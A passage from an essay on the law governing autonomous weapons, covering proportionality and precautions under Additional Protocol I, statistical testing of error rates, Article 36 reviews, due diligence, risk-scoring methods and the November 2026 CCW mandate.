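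A commander who does not know the probability cannot calculate even the average number of deaths. If the chance of killing twenty people is somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent, the average could be anything from 0.4 to 6 deaths. The treaty does not specify whether to use the middle of that range or the top.

The ICRC's approach is stricter than averaging. The ICRC asks commanders to consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect effects such as those of damaging critical infrastructure, and to ensure that every possible strike is proportionate. If hitting the tank in the town would cause excessive harm, the commander may not launch the munition over an area that includes the town, even if it will probably find a tank in a field. The commander would have to draw a smaller search area or shorten the flight, which is often easy and avoids disputes about averages.

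Several states insist that the military advantage be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are connected, as when loitering munitions destroy radars to enable an assault on an air-defence system. It adds that an attack must be a finite event. Otherwise a commander could justify almost any civilian loss by the advantage of winning the war.

### Precautions

An AWS's sensors do the last check on a target, so meeting the duty in Article 57 to do "everything feasible to verify" the target depends on them. The commander therefore has to know how well they work in the place and weather of the attack. The Stockholm experts expected users to know what kinds of object the weapon might strike, what could affect its sensors, how to intervene, and how likely it was to malfunction or misidentify a target, but did not expect them to understand the code in depth.

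The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is harder to apply to an AWS. The duty applies if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but when an AWS is out of radio contact, there may be nobody who could notice either. Bruun and colleagues found that a number of states read Article 57 as requiring human judgement while the weapon applies force. Germany has argued that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will behave foreseeably, and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself.

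The German reading makes sense for an interceptor that has seconds to stop a missile, but for a munition that circles a town for hours, it relies heavily on a forecast made at launch. The ICRC wants designs that let users monitor the weapon and switch it off in time, with a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where that is impossible. It does not think these features alone fulfil the duty.

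It also means that an army cannot excuse itself from a precaution by choosing a weapon that makes the precaution impossible. If a remotely piloted drone could do the job and let its pilot call off the strike, the law may require the army to use that drone instead. Wood relies on the same duty, to choose the means that harms civilians least, when he argues that an attacker may have to use an AWS instead of a bomb. Both arguments can be right, because one compares the AWS with a drone and the other compares it with a bomb. But both comparisons require an estimate of how many civilians the AWS would kill, and if that estimate ranges from one to thirty, the duty gives the commander little guidance.

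The user of an AWS that hits a bus has not always violated the rules on attacks. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the fault and the attacker took enough care, but they have not settled how much care is enough. A commander who knew that most of the munition's flags would be wrong could hardly call the strike on the bus an accident. The case is harder if the commander did not know this because nobody had tested the munition in a town. Trumbull's standard covers the information that attackers have and the information they "reasonably should have", so ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable to launch the munition without finding out.

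## What must be done before such a weapon is used, and who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An army can find out how a munition behaves in a town by testing it in one, or in a good imitation. Testing is an ex ante standard, a requirement that applies before anyone uses the weapon. Other such standards could be legal review, limits on where and for how long an army may use the weapon, and a new review after any change to it. States accepted the general idea in 2019, when the CCW's expert group affirmed a principle, quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, that calls for assessing and reducing the risks of new weapon technologies at every stage from design to deployment. The principle is not binding, and it leaves open how much testing is enough.

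### What a test can show

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of a munition and it never makes a wrongful attack. If its true rate of wrongful attacks were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when every trial is clean, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials. A single mistake in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

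That may not be good enough. In the earlier example of a crowded area, the munition could wrongly flag at most about 0.08 per cent of non-targets if 92 per cent of its flags were to be right. To demonstrate a rate that low with the same confidence, testers would have to present it with about 3,700 non-targets and see no wrong flags. Testing with recorded images would be fairly cheap, but using real vehicles would cost far more.

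The trials must also be independent and resemble the battle. Three hundred flights past the same ten lorries on one afternoon reveal little about other lorries. If the testers hold 290 trials in a desert and ten in a town, and all ten town trials are clean, the results are still consistent with an error rate in towns of up to about 26 per cent. An enemy who learns what causes the munition to make errors will also try to cause them, and no sample of past trials covers that.

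Limits on where and when the weapon can be used help because they keep it within the conditions it was tested in. An army that has tested a munition only over open country in daylight can forbid its use anywhere else or at night. Blanchard and colleagues list ways to enforce such limits, including geofencing (software that keeps the weapon inside a set area), remote deactivation and a maximum operating time. However, a geofence does not stop families from fleeing into the area after launch.

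The American directive on autonomy in weapons already contains standards of this kind. *LAWS Need Laws* (2025) describes the directive's standards for safety features and testing, which are meant to limit the consequences of unintended attacks. It also describes a technical and legal review that most autonomous weapons must pass before development continues. The article suggests that the directive should require more explicit thought about the law of war. A government can also rewrite its own directive, as the American government is now doing.

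### Legal review, and review again

Bhuta discussed the legal review of weapons in a talk at King's College London. According to the abstract published by the college, legal review has come to play "an almost totemic role" in reassuring the public that states will use military AI responsibly, although little has been written about it and governments reveal even less about their practice. The abstract describes repeated review throughout a system's life as necessary for lawful use, but expresses much less certainty about what a review must include to be sufficient.

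A howitzer changes little after its review, but a weapon's software may change every month, and some software keeps learning in use. The abstract quotes a House of Lords committee that wanted the British government to show it had an effective system for reviewing such weapons, including "thresholds for triggering a new review".

Such thresholds are hard to set because a reviewer cannot tell from the size of a software change what it will affect. Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen needs no new review, but adding pictures of ambulances to the training data may also change how the software classifies tractors. It would be safer to require a new review after any change to the part of the software that selects targets, and before any use against a new kind of target or in a new kind of place.

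Soldiers may not have time to wait for a full review of each modification. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium in May 2025 at which lawyers and engineers discussed the conflict between reviewing modifications and making them quickly enough to counter enemy deception. If the enemy puts out heated decoys on Monday, a unit may want new software by Tuesday. Refusing the change could also put civilians at risk, because the old software no longer works as tested. One compromise would be to run the new version through a fixed set of tests overnight and do the full review afterward. The developers should not see the tests, or they will build software that passes them but does little else well.

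Buchan (2026) argues that a proper Article 36 review is a "dyadic" process that can also help inform commanders how to use complex technology lawfully. This seems the most useful approach, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject a loitering munition will probably approve it, since some uses of it are lawful. If the reviewer could attach conditions, they might instead approve it only against tanks, in open country, for up to an hour, and the commander would receive those limits along with the munition.

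### Due diligence

Article 36 binds the states that joined Additional Protocol I, and the United States is not one of them. Due diligence might also apply to states outside the Protocol. In *'Handle with Care'* (2024), Antonio Coco and Talita Dias use the term for a flexible standard of care that appears in many international obligations to prevent harm. They find three main sources for it that matter here.

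In the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and Dias read "knowingly" to include what a state should have known. They think a state that permits the use of AI in situations it wasn't trained for may be taken to know of the danger, since engineers have documented that AI may fail in such situations. If the same reasoning applies to attacks, a commander's superiors could hardly plead that they didn't know a munition trained in the desert might fail in a town.

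The no-harm principle requires states to do what they feasibly can to prevent significant harm across their borders, and to take more care when the possible harm is worse. It covers even a small chance of disaster. But the principle grew largely out of disputes such as one over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farms in the United States. It therefore applies more naturally to a weapons test that goes wrong near a border than to an attack on an enemy.

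The best candidate is the duty to ensure respect for IHL, in Article 1 of each of the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It applies in peacetime, and Coco and Dias argue that it covers states that develop, buy or sell military AI as well as those that use it. They propose that states meet their duties through impact assessments, testing, training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

Due diligence has a serious weakness as a standard for what a state must do beforehand. Coco and Dias accept that a state breaches these particular duties only if the harm occurs, so a state that skips its tests but happens to cause no harm has not breached them. By contrast, a party to Additional Protocol I breaks the law by skipping an Article 36 review, even if it never fires the weapon. The due diligence standard also varies with circumstances and with what a state can do, so a ministry cannot use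 it to work out whether to run 300 trials or 3,000. A court can still use it afterwards to assess whether 300 was reasonable.

### What Bhuta and the Global Commission asked for

Speaking on Australian radio in May 2025, after a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, Bhuta made a similar point about existing law. In Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta discusses the use of AI in warfare* (2025), Bhuta says that states need to commit themselves on how they will "make these rules effective in the creation and use of such systems", and that the world does not need new substantive rules on how to fight. Bhuta thought international law had a role in these commitments, and that a treaty could also help to settle who is responsible when a system violates IHL. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos had raised a similar question nine years earlier, but by 2025 Bhuta was asking states for a specific commitment.

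By then Bhuta was also one of 18 members of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), set up by the Dutch government. Edinburgh Law School (2025) lists Bhuta as one of three international lawyers on the commission, and reports that Bhuta helped convene a workshop in Edinburgh that March where experts discussed twenty draft policy notes. The commission's report came out in September. Bhuta led or co-led one strand of the commission's work but was not on the drafting committee, so the report's recommendations are the commission's and not necessarily in Bhuta's own words.

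GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers military AI in general. It recommends work at every stage of a system's life, from planning to disposal, because the soldiers who use a system may have little ability to correct faults built into it. Developers should work out at the planning stage which laws apply. They should also keep records of training data, settings, software patches and the points where people intervened, so that investigators can trace a mistake to its source. Operators should report malfunctions, and armies should train them not to trust the machine too readily.

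The commission wants these weapons tested as rigorously as armies test other safety-critical systems. It asks for more frequent tests of systems that learn in use, repeatable checks after "significant updates", and legal audits after deployment. Risk assessments should go deeper where there is more cause for concern. The commission also thinks that Article 36 reviews alone may not be enough, because private companies now develop so much military technology. A review that begins when the army receives the product comes too late to change the design, so the commission wants governments to use their contracts to demand early evidence of reduced risk.

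That last proposal is probably the most practical, since a company that wants the contract will produce the evidence. But the report does not define a significant update or give an acceptable error rate, and it is not binding. The commission does argue that due diligence already obliges states to develop robust testing procedures, and that this duty grows as risks change and experts agree on better methods. If so, the commission's recommendations might one day help show what a careful state would have done.

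### Scoring the risk

Someone still has to decide when a tested and reviewed weapon is safe enough. Blanchard and colleagues offer a method, adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that divides risk into four parts.

- Hazard is whatever can cause the harm, such as a large warhead, a long flight, or software that learns in the field.
- Exposure covers the people and things within its reach, including power stations and the army's own troops.
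- Vulnerability means the features that would make harm worse, as when people cannot leave or depend on medical devices.
- Response covers whatever reduces the risk, from a remote off-switch to outside audits.

The parts of a risk affect one another. Evacuating a town reduces exposure, but the people who stay are often old or ill, and so more vulnerable. One failure can also set off others. For example, a weapon may malfunction and attack several wrong targets while jamming disables its off-switch.

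The assessor then places each possible harm in a table by severity and likelihood. This is the version that Blanchard and colleagues use as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
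| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Weak evidence counts against the weapon. If assessors put a wrongful attack in the first column on poor evidence, it could rank with a second-column danger supported by strong evidence. If the harm is serious, its risk rating rises from negligible to high. This is a good rule for the munition with ten clean trials in a town.

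The columns are far too wide for weapons. A serious harm would count as negligible whether its chance of happening was 19 per cent or one in a million. The rating also depends on whether the likelihood is for one launch or many. A munition with a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful attack on each launch falls in the first column. Over 100 independent launches, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63 per cent, which falls in the fourth column and would raise the weapon's rating from negligible to extreme. Blanchard and colleagues present the table only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as one remedy.

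### Whose tolerance counts?

A score is not yet a decision, because people can agree on a risk and disagree about whether to accept it. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add the community's tolerance, and borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military purpose is in the particular case. The letters *a* and *b* are the general weights the community gives to the principle and to the military interest. A high result favours protecting the principle, and so stricter limits on the weapon.

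Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers into the formula, with good reason. Suppose two governments both rate the interference at 4 and give the two interests equal general weight. One rates the military purpose at 2 and gets a result of 2. The other, which fears invasion, rates the purpose at 16 and gets 0.25. The formula shows that they disagree about the military purpose, but it provides no way to determine which government is right.

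It also suits proportionality, which already involves weighing harm against advantage, better than distinction, which forbids a commander to aim at civilians however important the purpose. A tolerance for risk can therefore apply only to mistakes and incidental harm, within the limits that distinction sets.

The main difficulty is defining the community. British regulators divide industrial risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable under laws made by a parliament that most of the people at risk can vote for. A farmer who lives beside an enemy depot has no vote in the country that launches the munition. That country gets most of the benefit, while the farmer bears much of the risk. Blanchard and colleagues recognise that a global community is harder to define than a national one, and want the armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to deliberate in a legitimate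 forum. No such forum has the authority to set a threshold for everyone, and if one did, somebody would still have to decide who could speak for the farmer.

### Bans and the duty to decide

In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm.

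The word "sufficiently" means that the ICRC's proposed ban also needs a threshold, and someone must still decide where to set it. But unlike a balance of interests, the ban would not let a government justify an unpredictable weapon by how badly it needed one. That is an advantage because governments at war nearly always think their need is great. A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning weapons that fail a minimum standard of predictability and applying risk-based rules to the rest.

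Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whose chapter appears in the same 2016 book as Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's, would not accept any threshold, however many trials a weapon completed without failure. They compare waging war to public administration, where an official who has power over people must genuinely consider the case and may not settle it in advance by a rigid rule. In their view, armed forces owe a similar duty even to enemy nationals, and a state breaches it when it hands lethal decisions to a machine whose possible choices its programmers fixed beforehand.

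Their argument explains why people want an official to be able to change course, which error rates don't explain. It is less clear about when the official must exercise this discretion. If the duty lasts until impact, firing a long-range missile that nobody can recall seems to violate it. If a careful decision at launch is enough, a commander who sends a munition against one known radar for ten minutes may satisfy it. The objection is much stronger against a munition that searches a town for five hours, because by then the commander's decision may have little to do with the person the munition kills.

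### The CCW in November 2026

States had a chance to settle some of this when the CCW's parties met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

Løvold, who is openly critical of the outcome, describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a draft for a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and "articulate measures" to strengthen its implementation. Of the drafts he describes, this was the closest to what Bhuta had asked for on the radio, but nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. By about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an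 instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

On 21 November the parties agreed to a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called this a significant achievement. He told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

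The coalition has the better case on the wording, but the loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the consensus rule. Even with that word in the mandate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the result. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Willing states could then agree on a minimum standard of testing without waiting for the others, who would not have to follow it. For now, each government decides how much error it will accept from its own weapons, usually in an unpublished review.
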